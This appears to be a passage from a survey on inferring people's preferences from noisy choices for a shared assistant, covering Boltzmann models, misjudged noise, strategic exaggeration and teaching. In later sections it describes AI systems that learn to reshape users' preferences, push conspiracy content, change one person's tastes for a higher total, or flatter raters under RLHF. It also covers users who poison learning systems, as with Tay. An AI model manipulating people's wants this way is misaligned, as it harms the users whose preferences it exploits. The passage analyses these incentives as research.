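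If they made no mistakes, Dana would always choose noodles and Eli would always choose tacos. They would make the same choices if noodles, pizza and tacos were worth 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to Dana and 0, 0.1 and 0.9 to Eli. Pizza would then be the worst choice, with a sum of 0.2. The assistant couldn't tell the two cases apart however long it watched.

At β = 5, Dana chooses pizza 27% of the time if it is worth 0.4 to her and noodles 0.6, but less than 2% of the time if pizza is worth 0.1 and noodles 0.9. A single choice of pizza multiplies the odds that pizza is worth 0.4 rather than 0.1 by about 15, while each choice of noodles reduces them by about a quarter. An assistant that knows β can calculate the gaps in value from how often a person chooses each option. Dana chooses noodles $e$ times as often as pizza, so the gap is 1/5 = 0.2.

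The evidence disappears as β grows, because she hardly ever makes a mistake:

| β | Dana chooses noodles | Dana chooses pizza | Dana chooses tacos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 5 | 71% | 26% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.0006% |

To compare pizza with noodles, the assistant also has to know how much Eli prefers pizza to noodles, his least favourite. The less noisy his choices are, the less often he chooses noodles: about once in 28 turns at β = 5, once in 459 at β = 10, and once in 166,000 at β = 20. Too much noise also makes the comparison less precise. After 100 choices by each person, the assistant's estimate of pizza's lead over noodles in the sum (actually 0.2) has a standard error of about 0.12 at β = 5 and about 0.35 at β = 1.

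Fickinger and colleagues prove two theorems about the limit where people make no mistakes. In their model, people repeatedly choose among a fixed set of options, and the assistant sees the choices but not the rewards. The assistant uses an explore-then-commit strategy, letting people choose for a while and then settling on one option. Its regret is the total welfare it loses compared with choosing the best option every time.

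With one person, the regret is zero (their Theorem 5), since she always picks the best option and the assistant only has to copy her. A little noise does no great harm. Chan and colleagues showed, for the assistive bandit, that if a person suggests the best option more often than any other, an assistant that picks the most frequent suggestion keeps its expected regret bounded, however long the interaction lasts. The assistant doesn't need to know how much better the best option is.

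With several people, there are preferences for which the regret grows linearly with time (Theorem 6). For example, Dana and Eli make the same choices in the case where pizza is worth 0.4 to each of them as in the case where it is worth 0.1, so the assistant can't tell the two cases apart from their choices. If it settles on noodles or tacos, it loses 0.2 a day in the first case. If it settles on pizza, it loses 0.7 a day in the second. Whichever option it settles on, its regret keeps growing in one of the cases.

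Even if Dana never made mistakes, the assistant could get this information by offering her a choice between pizza and a gamble that gives her noodles with probability $p$ and tacos otherwise. She would switch to the gamble when $p$ passes two thirds, which shows that pizza is worth two thirds as much as noodles on a scale where tacos are worth 0. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that people choose only among the options themselves.

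The assistant can also learn more from noisy choices by controlling the options. If it offers Eli only pizza and noodles, the odds between them stay at 7.4 to 1, by Luce's condition, but every choice now gives evidence about the gap between the two, compared with only 29% before. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a single expert who carries out tasks with many steps. The algorithm first watches the expert in each available environment, then repeatedly chooses the environment where it would learn most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. In the paper's experiments, this needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally good reward. The paper assumes that the expert is noisy in much the same way as in the Boltzmann model, and that the learner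 knows how noisy.

### Reading strength from mistakes

The assistant infers how strongly people prefer things from how often they make mistakes, so if it misjudges their error rate, it will also misjudge the strength of their preferences. Suppose Eli chooses lunch in a hurry, so his β is 2, while Dana's is 5, and the assistant assumes 5 for both. Choices depend only on β times the utilities, so it concludes that noodles, pizza and tacos are worth 0, 0.16 and 0.24 to Eli. The totals for the two of them are now 0.60 for noodles, 0.56 for pizza and 0.24 for tacos. The assistant therefore books noodles every day, which gives them 0.2 less total utility each time than pizza would. More data would make the assistant more confident without correcting the error.

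If the assistant misjudged β by the same factor for both of them, every gap would change by that factor and the assistant would still choose pizza. The harm comes from differences between people that the assistant doesn't know about. In this example, if it is right about Dana's β, it will still choose pizza as long as Eli's true β is between half and twice what it assumes. In general, though, an assistant that assumes the same β for everyone gives less weight to the wishes of people who are hurried, distracted or new to the task.

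This problem doesn't arise with one person. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that, with unlimited data, a learner that uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong β still ranks all policies in the right order, and that no other error in the model preserves the full ranking. If the learner only needs to find the best policy, it can be wrong about much more, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. But these guarantees don't cover the scale of the reward, and a sum over several people depends on it.

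People can also differ in how their mistakes change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that the Boltzmann model describes a failure to optimise, not learning or exploration. A newcomer who tries every lunch option once is exploring, but an assistant that assumes a constant β will read this as indifference. The paper addresses this by letting her estimate of the rewards approach the truth at a limited rate.

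Designers often pick β in advance, and most current methods that keep a belief over rewards require this, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper tested its own method with every combination of true and assumed β, using four values that produced behaviour from random to optimal in small grid worlds. The effect of a wrong value depended on both the size of the error and the amount of data.

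### How well the model fits people

*AssistanceZero* offers a direct comparison with real behaviour, because its researchers knew what the players were trying to build. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses from a visible blueprint. In half of the sessions the player worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. The researchers then scored eight models' predictions of the players' actions by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the action the player took, so lower scores are better.

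The researchers used reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness to train a model that approximated Boltzmann choice based on the value of building alone. On the sessions where people built alone, its cross-entropy was 12.23, compared with 1.89 for the best model trained to imitate the recordings. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the imitation model typically gave the player's actual move a probability of about 15%, and the Boltzmann approximation gave it about 1 in 200,000. Guessing evenly among the game's more than 20,000 actions would score about 10, so the approximation did worse than guessing.

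It also built far faster than people, completing 79% of the house in the first three minutes, compared with their 25%. An assistant that expected people to work this fast could easily misread them. If a player hadn't started on the roof after five minutes, the assistant might conclude that she didn't want one.

This is strong evidence against using such a model without any human data, but weaker evidence against the formula. The network only approximated Boltzmann choice and, unlike the imitation models, was not trained on data from human players. Another value of β might have fitted better. But changing β only makes the modelled person more or less random, and real players may also have habits unrelated to the value of their actions, such as finishing one wall before starting the next.

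The researchers' preferred model combined planning with imitation. It searches for actions that earn a high reward, but starts from the probabilities of the imitation model. In its simplest form, the idea adds one factor to the Boltzmann formula:

$$P(a) \propto h(a)\, e^{\beta u(a)},$$

where $h(a)$ is the probability that she takes $a$ out of habit. The version trained on all the recordings had a cross-entropy of 1.98, and it built at almost the same speed as people, completing 26% of the house after three minutes and 75% after ten (people completed 80%). The pure imitation model built only 9% and 41%, probably because its small errors accumulated. In tests with simulated players, models of the combined kind also seemed to produce the best assistants.

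The imitation models predicted people better when they could use the whole session history, not just the current state. *AssistanceZero*'s explanation is that people's actions depend on more than the current state, and that the history can also show how skilled a player is. This matters for Dana and Eli's assistant because how it should interpret each person's mistakes depends on how skilled or careful that person is.

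*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) models mistakes that people repeat. The ordinary Boltzmann model treats the noise in each choice as independent, so taking a wrong turn today doesn't make someone more likely to take it tomorrow. The alternative applies noisy choice to whole policies. A person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but she sticks to the one she has, so after seeing her make a mistake, the assistant expects her to make it again. In the paper's experiments, this model predicted people's behaviour better than the ordinary one. The paper also concludes that if the Boltzmann model can't explain what people do when their reward is known, it can't be used to infer the correct reward from their behaviour.

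### How much does a small error matter?

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferences about their preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it may not. In tasks with a continuous range of actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and the inferred reward can still be badly wrong.

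Their example has actions between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ that determines whether low or high actions are better. The person follows the Boltzmann model, except that if θ is almost 0, she is hugely more likely to take actions in one tiny interval. The interval can be so small that this hardly changes her behaviour overall. But if the interval lies near 1 and the learner sees an action from it, a learner using the Boltzmann model will infer that θ is high, when the action is really evidence that θ is almost 0.

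Hong and colleagues regard such cases as contrived, and they prove a bound on the error in the inferred parameters under an extra condition. Roughly, the condition is that as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. The expected squared error is then at most $2/c$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the assumed behaviour, averaged over the situations the person gets into. Here $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds, and the divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

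They also tested this with data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position, and its error fell steadily as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-optimal play towards imitation of how they actually played.

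Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that the distance between two sets of reward parameters is a poor guide to whether it is safe to act on one instead of the other. Doubling a reward changes its parameters but not the decisions it leads to, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite decisions. They therefore use a measure that ignores scale and compares how two rewards rank policies. With this measure, they prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees that a small error in the behaviour leads to only a small error in the reward.

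This can happen when someone is nearly indifferent between two options. If she picks one 51% of the time and the other 49%, a change of two percentage points in her behaviour reverses the preference that the learner infers. Under a measure that ignores scale, this reversal is the largest possible error. But it does little harm when the assistant adds up several people's rewards, because she hardly cares which option she gets. The measure that ignores scale also treats a wrong β as no error, although a wrong β can lead the assistant to choose the wrong lunch. So a measure that keeps the scale is more relevant to a sum over people, and the negative result is less worrying than it looks.

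Skalse and Abate's result about discounting is harder to dismiss. If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, its inference is badly wrong for some rewards. A gain of 90 now and a loss of 100 at the next step cancel out at a discount factor of 0.9, so they don't affect the person's choices. At 0.91 they add up to a loss of 1, which can outweigh everything she actually cares about. This problem affects models based on the value of acting alone, but not models based on immediate reward, which have no discount factor. It may disappear if the assistant knows enough about the form of people's rewards to rule out such cases.

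Skalse and Abate's results concern the worst case, so they don't show how large the errors are for the kinds of mistakes people usually make. When Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who overestimated their control over events, small errors in the model of behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared several known departures from rational choice, also in simulation. An assistant that knew the type of irrationality could often infer the reward well, and sometimes better than it could from a rational person. When it instead assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10 for everyone, its performance fell by far more than it varied between types of irrationality.

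Pooling people's choices into a single model creates a further source of error. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually uses the Boltzmann formula for two options, so the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends on the difference between the responses' scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses and circular preferences. Raters prefer $b$ to $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ to $c$ 94% of the time, and $c$ to $b$ 64% of the time. No set of scores can produce this pattern. On a weighted average of the comparisons, the raters favour $a$ and $b$ over $c$ and $d$, but the best-fitting scores give $a$ and $b$ a lower average than $c$ and $d$. Such circles can arise even if every rater is consistent. If one person ranks the options $b, d, c$, another $d, c, b$ and a third $c, b, d$, each of the three circular preferences has a two-to-one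 majority. Modelling each person separately avoids this problem, but the assistant then needs to know each person's β.

As Skalse and Abate note, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner that simply prefers simple explanations cannot work out both a person's reward and how she acts on it from one set of data. One way round this is to measure each person's mistakes on a task whose goal is known, as *AssistanceZero* did with its blueprints. The assistant could ask Dana and Eli to order a few lunches for a colleague whose tastes it knows, and estimate each one's β from the errors. The estimates would help only if Dana and Eli are as careful, or as hurried, when they order for themselves.

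## Responses the model leaves out: exaggerating, teaching and adapting

An assistant that misjudges how careful people are makes mistakes even when everyone chooses sincerely. Other errors arise when people respond to the assistant. Someone may exaggerate to pull a shared decision their way, act oddly to make their wishes clear, or come to want different things because of what the assistant does. If the assistant models people as following a fixed policy that leaves out such a response, it still treats every action as evidence about a wish, and so attributes to people wishes they don't have.

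### Exaggerating about a shared budget

Suppose $n$ colleagues share a travel budget, in thousands of dollars, and the assistant sets it. Each person thinks some amount θ is right, and her loss from a budget $m$ is $(m-\theta)^2$. The assistant wants to minimize the total loss, so if it knew everyone's θ, it would choose the average. It doesn't, so it asks each person for a figure $r$. She incurs a penalty of $c(r-\theta)^2$ for giving a figure she doesn't believe in, perhaps because she has to defend it to her colleagues.

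The assistant uses the Boltzmann model with immediate reward, which here is only the cost of giving a false figure:

$$P(r \mid \theta) \propto e^{-\beta c (r-\theta)^2}.$$

In the model, each person's report follows a bell curve centred on her true wish. If the assistant starts with no reason to expect one wish over another, its best estimate of each wish is the report itself, and it sets $m$ to the average report.

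A strategic person knows this and minimises her whole loss, $(m-\theta)^2 + c(r-\theta)^2$. Raising her report by 1 raises the budget by $1/n$, so the derivative of her loss with respect to $r$ is zero when

$$\frac{2}{n}(m-\theta) + 2c(r-\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r = \theta + \frac{\theta - m}{nc}.$$

She starts from her true wish and moves away from the budget she expects. With ten people and $c = 0.1$, $nc$ is 1 and the formula becomes $r = 2\theta - m$. Her distance from the average then looks twice as large as it is. If the budget is going to be 50 and she wants 60, she reports 70. (With more people and the same $c$, she would exaggerate less.)

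If all ten people do this, the budget still equals their average wish, $\bar\theta$. Averaging the formula over everyone gives $m = \bar\theta + (\bar\theta - m)/(nc)$, which holds only if $m = \bar\theta$. The exaggerations cancel, so people have gone to the trouble of exaggerating without changing the budget.

The exaggerations no longer cancel out if only some people exaggerate. Suppose the average wish is 50, and three of the ten people, who want 80 on average, are strategic. The other seven report their true wishes, which add up to 260. The budget $m$ must then satisfy $10m = 260 + 2 \times 240 - 3m$, so $m = 740/13 \approx 56.9$. The three report about 103 on average. For a strategic person who wants 80, the loss falls from 900 to about 586, including what she loses by reporting a false figure. For a sincere person who wants 37, it rises from 169 to about 397. The total loss from the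 budget rises by about 480, and the people left worse off are those who behaved as the assistant assumed.

### A perfect fit to the wrong wishes

The assistant can't detect this from the reports. A strategic person who wants 80 and reports 103 gives the same report as a sincere person who wants 103. If the assistant asks her repeatedly, her answers scatter around 103 in the same kind of bell curve. If she makes Boltzmann mistakes over her whole loss, the curve is about 5% narrower, because a slip also moves the budget and so increases her loss a little more. An assistant that estimates β from the data would conclude that she is a slightly more careful person who wants 103.

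The honest model therefore passes the usual tests, because it fits past reports and predicts new ones. More data makes the assistant more confident in its mistaken estimate of people's wishes. To notice the problem, the assistant would need other information, such as what a trip actually costs or how the same person answers in a group of a different size, since a sincere person's answer wouldn't depend on group size.

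Exaggerated wishes can lead the assistant to a bad decision even when they average out to the right budget. Suppose five people want a budget of 40 and five want 60, and all of them exaggerate because they expect the assistant to take the average. They report 30 and 70, so the budget is still 50. The assistant then considers giving each half of the group its own budget, at an administrative cost equivalent to a loss of 2,000. Each person's loss is the squared difference between the budget and what they want. The shared budget therefore causes a total loss of 10 × 10² = 1,000, and splitting the group isn't worth it. But the assistant calculates a loss of 10 × 20² = 4,000 from the reports, so it splits the group.

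The same thing can happen when people compare outputs. Kleine Buening and colleagues define a strategic rater as someone who answers every comparison by the usual noisy-choice formula, but with false reward parameters. They chose this definition because a rater who altered single answers might only be correcting her own mistakes. They show that one strategic rater can ruin the outcome even when the standard model fits the data exactly.

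### Misleading by demonstration

People can also mislead an assistant by what they do. Fickinger and colleagues tested this with two simulated people on a 5 × 6 grid. Each square has three features, and a person's reward for being there is a weighted sum of them. Each person demonstrates one 40-step path. The assistant pools the two paths, finds the single reward that best explains both under a Boltzmann model of whole paths, and acts on it.

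The second person's weights on the three features are 0.9, 1 and 0. An optimisation program searched for her best path, counting both her reward along the way and the path's effect on the assistant. Her best path was the honest one, which she would take if nobody were watching, when the first person cared only about the first feature, but a misleading one when the first person cared only about the third. This is probably because she values the first feature almost as much as her favourite, so she loses little from the compromise, whereas she doesn't value the third at all. A designer therefore can't sort people into fixed honest and strategic types, because the same person may be honest in one group and misleading in another.

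The experiment covers two pairings of simulated people and doesn't show how often misleading the assistant benefits the person who does it. It also uses an assistant that fits one reward to two people, which is a poor model even if both are sincere. But the assistant that set the budget estimated each person's wish separately and was still misled, so pooling isn't the cause of the problem.

Designers might hope that a good misleading demonstration is too hard to find. Fickinger and colleagues, in their follow-up, show that for this kind of learner it isn't. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the feature totals of a path $\tau$, such as the number of steps on grass and on gravel. When the learner has found the best-fitting reward, the totals it expects from its own behaviour equal the average of the totals in the demonstrations. If person $i$ wants the assistant's totals to be $\phi^*$, and there are $N$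 demonstrators, she therefore needs a path with

$$\phi(\tau_i) = N\phi^* - \sum_{j \ne i}\phi(\tau_j).$$

Suppose she wants the assistant to take 30 steps on grass and 10 on gravel, and the only other person has demonstrated 25 and 15. To make the average match what she wants, she should demonstrate 2 × 30 − 25 = 35 steps on grass and 2 × 10 − 15 = 5 on gravel. This is the budget example with $c = 0$, where exaggerating carries no penalty, so a strategic person reports whatever brings the average to her wish.

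Sometimes no path has the required totals, for example because one of them is negative. She then needs the path whose totals come closest. Finding it is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the grid and the length of the path. In the grid experiment this took very little time.

The method requires her to know what the others demonstrated and how the assistant learns, and few users know either. But to exaggerate in roughly the right direction, she needs only a sense of which way the others are pushing the assistant. Fickinger and colleagues compare this to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by sending it extreme messages. The comparison is loose, because the pranksters wanted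 to be entertained and also sent very many messages, but they knew that the system was learning from them and took advantage of that.

### Teaching

If there is only one demonstrator, the formula above reduces to $\phi(\tau) = \phi^*$, so she shows the assistant a path with the totals that she wants its behaviour to have. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea to compute good teaching demonstrations, trading off how closely the path matches those totals against her reward along it. The same calculation produces a helpful lesson when she is the only demonstrator, but a misleading one when she shares the assistant with people who disagree with her.

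In the office-supplies example, a person with $\theta = 0.49$ makes one of each item to signal that she wants the mixed batch. An assistant that assumes her policy is fixed, whatever the assistant does, misses this reason but still makes the best batch for her. In its model, only someone with $\theta$ exactly 0.5 makes one of each. It therefore gets her $\theta$ wrong by 0.01 and makes 50 of each, which is what she wanted.

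Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same in simulated navigation tasks, where the assistant used a Boltzmann model of people who ignore the assistant. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, demonstrations meant to teach led to lower regret than demonstrations in which the person just followed her reward. In one example, a person who just followed her reward went straight to the best place and stayed there, and the assistant learned little else. A person who was teaching visited both of the good places, and the assistant inferred something much closer to her true reward.

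The benefit depended on the β that the assistant assumed. If it assumes that people act at random, it learns nothing from what they do. If it assumes that they choose almost perfectly, many different rewards predict the same path, and the teacher cannot show which one is hers. The assistant did best with a value in between.

When people share the assistant, teaching can distort its decisions even if nobody means to. Dana and Eli's best shared lunch is pizza (worth 0.4 to each), although Dana prefers noodles (0.6 to her, 0 to Eli) and Eli prefers tacos. Dana thinks her occasional pizzas might confuse the assistant, so she chooses noodles 90% of the time, pizza 9% and tacos 1%. An assistant that assumes sincere choices with β = 5 calculates the gap between noodles and pizza as ln(90/9)/5 = 0.46, when it is really 0.2, and estimates that noodles are worth 0.90 to her and pizza 0.44. Adding Eli's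 true values gives 0.90 for noodles and 0.84 for pizza. The assistant therefore books noodles every day, so Dana's attempt to help has the same effect as exaggerating.

### Which wrong assumption costs more

An assistant that doesn't know whether people are teaching it could wrongly assume that they are, or that they aren't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake does more damage. They call a person literal if she simply acts on her reward, and pedagogic if she picks actions that inform an assistant that takes her literally. A literal assistant assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic assistant assumes that they are pedagogic.

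In their example, an assistant has to work out whether it may cross a lawn by watching a person walk past. If crossing is allowed, a literal person walks on the grass half the time and on the pavement the other half, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If crossing isn't allowed, both keep to the pavement. When the person takes the pavement, a literal assistant that started from even odds concludes that there is still a one-third chance that crossing is allowed, while a pedagogic assistant concludes that it certainly isn't.

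Suppose that crossing is worth 1 to everyone if it is allowed and −0.25 if it isn't. The literal assistant then always crosses, since a one-third chance is good enough, and the pedagogic assistant crosses only if it saw the person on the grass. The average results are:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal assistant** | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| **Pedagogic assistant** | 0.25 | 0.5 |

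Taking a teacher literally gives a result 0.125 worse than the best reply to her, and mistaking a literal person for a teacher falls short of the best reply by the same amount. But the second mistake leads to the worst result in the table.

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game in which the person and the assistant have the same payoff. The proof has three steps:

- With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic assistant does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best reply to her.
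- With a literal assistant, the pedagogic person does at least as well as the literal one, because teaching improves on literal behaviour or at least does no harm.
- With a literal person, the literal assistant does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it is the best reply to her.

Together, these steps imply that an assistant that wrongly ignores a person's teaching (a literal assistant with a pedagogic person) never does worse than one that wrongly expects it (a pedagogic assistant with a literal person). This is a good argument for the shortcut when the assistant helps only one person.

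The argument doesn't extend to several people, because its middle step depends on the shared payoff. Ana, for example, gains by overstating her taste for paperclips to the office assistant, while total welfare falls. The steps about the assistant's best reply still hold with total welfare in place of the shared payoff, but without the middle step to connect them, the order can be reversed.

The result is reversed in the budget example, where wrongly taking people literally does more harm than wrongly assuming that they exaggerate. Taking the three strategic people literally led to a budget of 56.9 when 50 was right, which added about 480 to the total loss. Suppose instead that the three are sincere and report 80 on average, but the assistant thinks they are exaggerating in the way described. The assistant then halves their distance from the average report, puts their wishes at 65, and sets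 the budget at 45.5, which adds about 200 to the total loss. The numbers would differ in other groups, so neither assumption is safer in general.

Milli and Dragan also compared the two assumptions on real behaviour, using an experiment that Mark Ho and colleagues had run with 60 people recruited online. Participants moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In half of the conditions, participants received only their own points. In the others, they knew that another person would watch their path and then act in a different grid, and that they would also receive that person's points. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

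The pedagogic assistant identified the true reward significantly less often with people who weren't teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were, which agrees with the theorem. Surprisingly, the literal assistant did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic assistant had done better with simulated teachers, so the problem was that real teachers don't behave like the model, even though the model's parameters came from human demonstrations.

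Part of the explanation is that people differ. In the teaching condition, the literal model described 30% of the participants better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. But at 90%, the pedagogic assistant would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

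A blend of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the participants' actions much better than either alone, but giving the pedagogic assistant this more accurate model didn't help it infer their rewards. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring wishes. Suppose three people want A and six want B. Of those who want A, two do $x$ and one does $y$. Of those who want B, two do $y$ and four do $z$. An accurate model matches these frequencies. An inaccurate model predicts that people who want B do $y$ two thirds of the time and $z$ one third.

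The accurate model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the inaccurate one does, but only $y$ leaves any doubt about what a person wants. A learner that starts from even odds treats $y$ as no evidence either way under the accurate model and as 2-to-1 evidence for B under the inaccurate one, which happens to match the actual proportion. It therefore gives the nine people's true wishes a joint probability of 0.125 with the accurate model and 0.148 with the inaccurate one.

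In this example, the starting belief is wrong because twice as many people want B as want A, and the inaccurate model makes up for the error. With the right starting odds, the accurate model does better (0.148 against 0.128). The point still matters in practice because designers rarely know the right starting odds, and because a model can gain accuracy by capturing habits unrelated to people's wishes. *AssistanceZero* compares its models by cross-entropy, which measures only prediction.

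### People who are still finding out what they like

To exaggerate or teach, a person has to know what she wants. Chan and colleagues simulated what happens when she doesn't. Each of four options gives a reward of 1 with some fixed, unknown probability and otherwise 0. In each of 50 rounds, the person asks for one option, and the assistant carries out either that one or another. Only she sees the reward.

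The researchers used five well-known strategies for learning in such problems. For each one, they trained one assistant with the correct model of the learner and another that assumed a person who already knows the best option and asks for it apart from occasional random slips. These slips are simpler than Boltzmann noise, but both models treat the person's knowledge as fixed. The table gives the change in total reward over the 50 rounds, compared with no assistant:

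| How the person learns | Assistant has the correct model | Assistant assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option if it paid, otherwise switches at random | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that she is still unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
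| Follows a nearly optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

All but one kind of learner did worse with the assistant that assumed they already knew the options' values than with no assistant. Nearly optimal learners did worse even with the correctly informed assistant, which Chan and colleagues attribute to its approximate training. For three of the five strategies, the assumption also led the assistant to give the options' true values less probability after five choices than it had at the start.

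Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and another pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, so the uncertain option is better on average. A person who always picks the option with the best average so far tries the uncertain one first. There is a 40% chance that it pays nothing, in which case she asks for the safe one next. An assistant that carries out her most frequent request, or her latest one if there is a tie, then chooses the safe option. She keeps asking for it and never learns that the uncertain option is better, so they lose an average of 0.1 per round for ever. Each repeated request also makes the assistant more confident that she prefers the safe option. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of learner can get stuck in this way when paired with an assistant that follows her most frequent request.

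An assistant that knows a person is learning can help her explore. In a variant where the assistant either chooses an option itself or lets her choose, the trained assistant first tried the options evenly so that she could experience them. It then let her choose for a while to see what she had learned, and settled on the option that seemed best. The assistant that assumed she already knew did not start by trying the options evenly.

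One kind of poor learner was also surprisingly easy to help. She repeats an option if it gave a reward and otherwise switches, so on her own she keeps abandoning good options after a single failure. But the assistant can tell from each request exactly whether the last option gave a reward, so it can do the learning for her. With the right model, the pair lost only 3.5 compared with always choosing the best option, close to the 3.2 lost by the best learner without help.

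Designers seldom know how a person learns, but a rough model may be good enough. The assistant trained for people who usually choose the option that has worked best so far, and occasionally try one at random, also helped the three other kinds of learner that weren't close to optimal. Using an assistant with a learner it wasn't trained for did harm in other cases, and all the learners were simulated, so it is unknown how far this holds for real people. None of these learners was strategic, so a designer can still build their learning into the assistance POMDP.

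### People whose wants change with what the assistant does

A person's wishes may also change, and the assistant may be the cause. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to cover this. At each step, the person has a parameter $\theta_t$, which stands for everything that affects how she judges outcomes, including her beliefs and moods. The assistant's actions affect both the next state and the next parameter.

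An assistance POMDP can represent such changes, since its hidden state already contains θ, but its reward is harder to define. When θ is constant, each person has one set of wishes for the assistant to satisfy, even if it doesn't know what they are. If θ changes, the designer has to decide whether the person's past, present or future wishes count, and Carroll and colleagues point out that adding θ to the state does not settle this.

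In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but would come to love them if an AI system kept showing them to him. At first, he rates being shown one at −100. Once he has changed, he rates each further one at 100, and he stays that way as long as they keep coming. A system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 exceeds the 0 from leaving him alone.

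If the assistant plans with a model in which Bob's wishes are constant, it has no reason to try to change them. But many systems learn by trial and error from people's actual reactions. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time in effect add up judgments in this way, whatever their designers assume about preferences. Such a system can learn to exploit people's changes of mind like any other regularity.

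A shared assistant has a further reason to change people's tastes, since it gains whenever they come to agree. Pizza gives Dana and Eli a total of 0.8 a day. If Eli had Dana's tastes, noodles would give them 1.2. Suppose ten days of noodles would change his tastes. Each of those days gives them 0.2 less than pizza would, and the assistant recovers the loss within five more days. By his original tastes, Eli now gets nothing from lunch, down from 0.4 a day.

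Judging everything by people's initial wishes has problems too. If Bob already loved conspiracy theories when the system learned his reward, it would keep showing them to him, and if he lost interest, it would try to win him back. Serving people's initial wishes can even push them away from those wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this initial wish would make him a poet and keep him one even after he came to hate the life.

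Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each has flaws. Judging the system by people's final wishes gives it the most freedom to change those wishes. They suggest that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback comes close to this, because people judge an answer after reading it, which may help explain why models learn to flatter their raters. Planning only one step ahead removes some incentives to influence people, but not all, since clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses trust only later. The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every person Bob might become, and in his case only doing nothing meets that test.

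*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats change as the normal case. It argues that assistants which target a user's currently inferred preferences become misaligned as cultures, generations and circumstances change. This is a danger even if the assistant has no effect on people. If Eli has made 100 choices with his old tastes, an assistant that assumes his tastes don't change will need to see about 100 choices with his new tastes before it gives the two equal weight.

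*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the more basic objection that we can't tell whether a system respects people's choices or has shaped what they want just from the fact that it satisfies their expressed preferences. The assistant that sees only lunch orders has the same problem. Once ten days of noodles have changed Eli's tastes, he chooses noodles as often as Dana does and is satisfied when he gets them. A Boltzmann model then fits his choices as well as it fits hers.

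## Short-sighted people and choices with a cost of their own

People exaggerate to an assistant, or teach it, to influence what it does later. Even when they know it is learning from them, they can lose this motive if they care too little about the future, or if a misleading choice would hurt them more than it could help. Sincere behaviour is then best for them, so a designer has a reason to assume it.

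### Looking one step ahead

A person's discount factor δ is how much a reward at the next step is worth to her compared with the same reward now. If she expects the rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, she tries to maximise $r_0 + \delta r_1 + \delta^2 r_2 + \dots$. She is myopic if δ = 0, because then only $r_0$ counts, and she makes the same choices as someone who plans over a horizon of one step.

A sincere person acts on her true preferences as if the assistant were not learning from her, but she may plan far ahead. A cook who soaks beans tonight for tomorrow's soup is sincere but not myopic. A myopic person can also be insincere if the assistant responds within the same step. In the travel-budget example, the assistant set the budget as soon as it had everyone's figures, so myopic people (δ = 0) would have exaggerated just as much.

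Short-sightedness makes a person sincere only if her choice rewards her immediately and the assistant responds later. If the choice brings her no immediate reward, as with a rating, she has no reason either to mislead the assistant or to tell it the truth.

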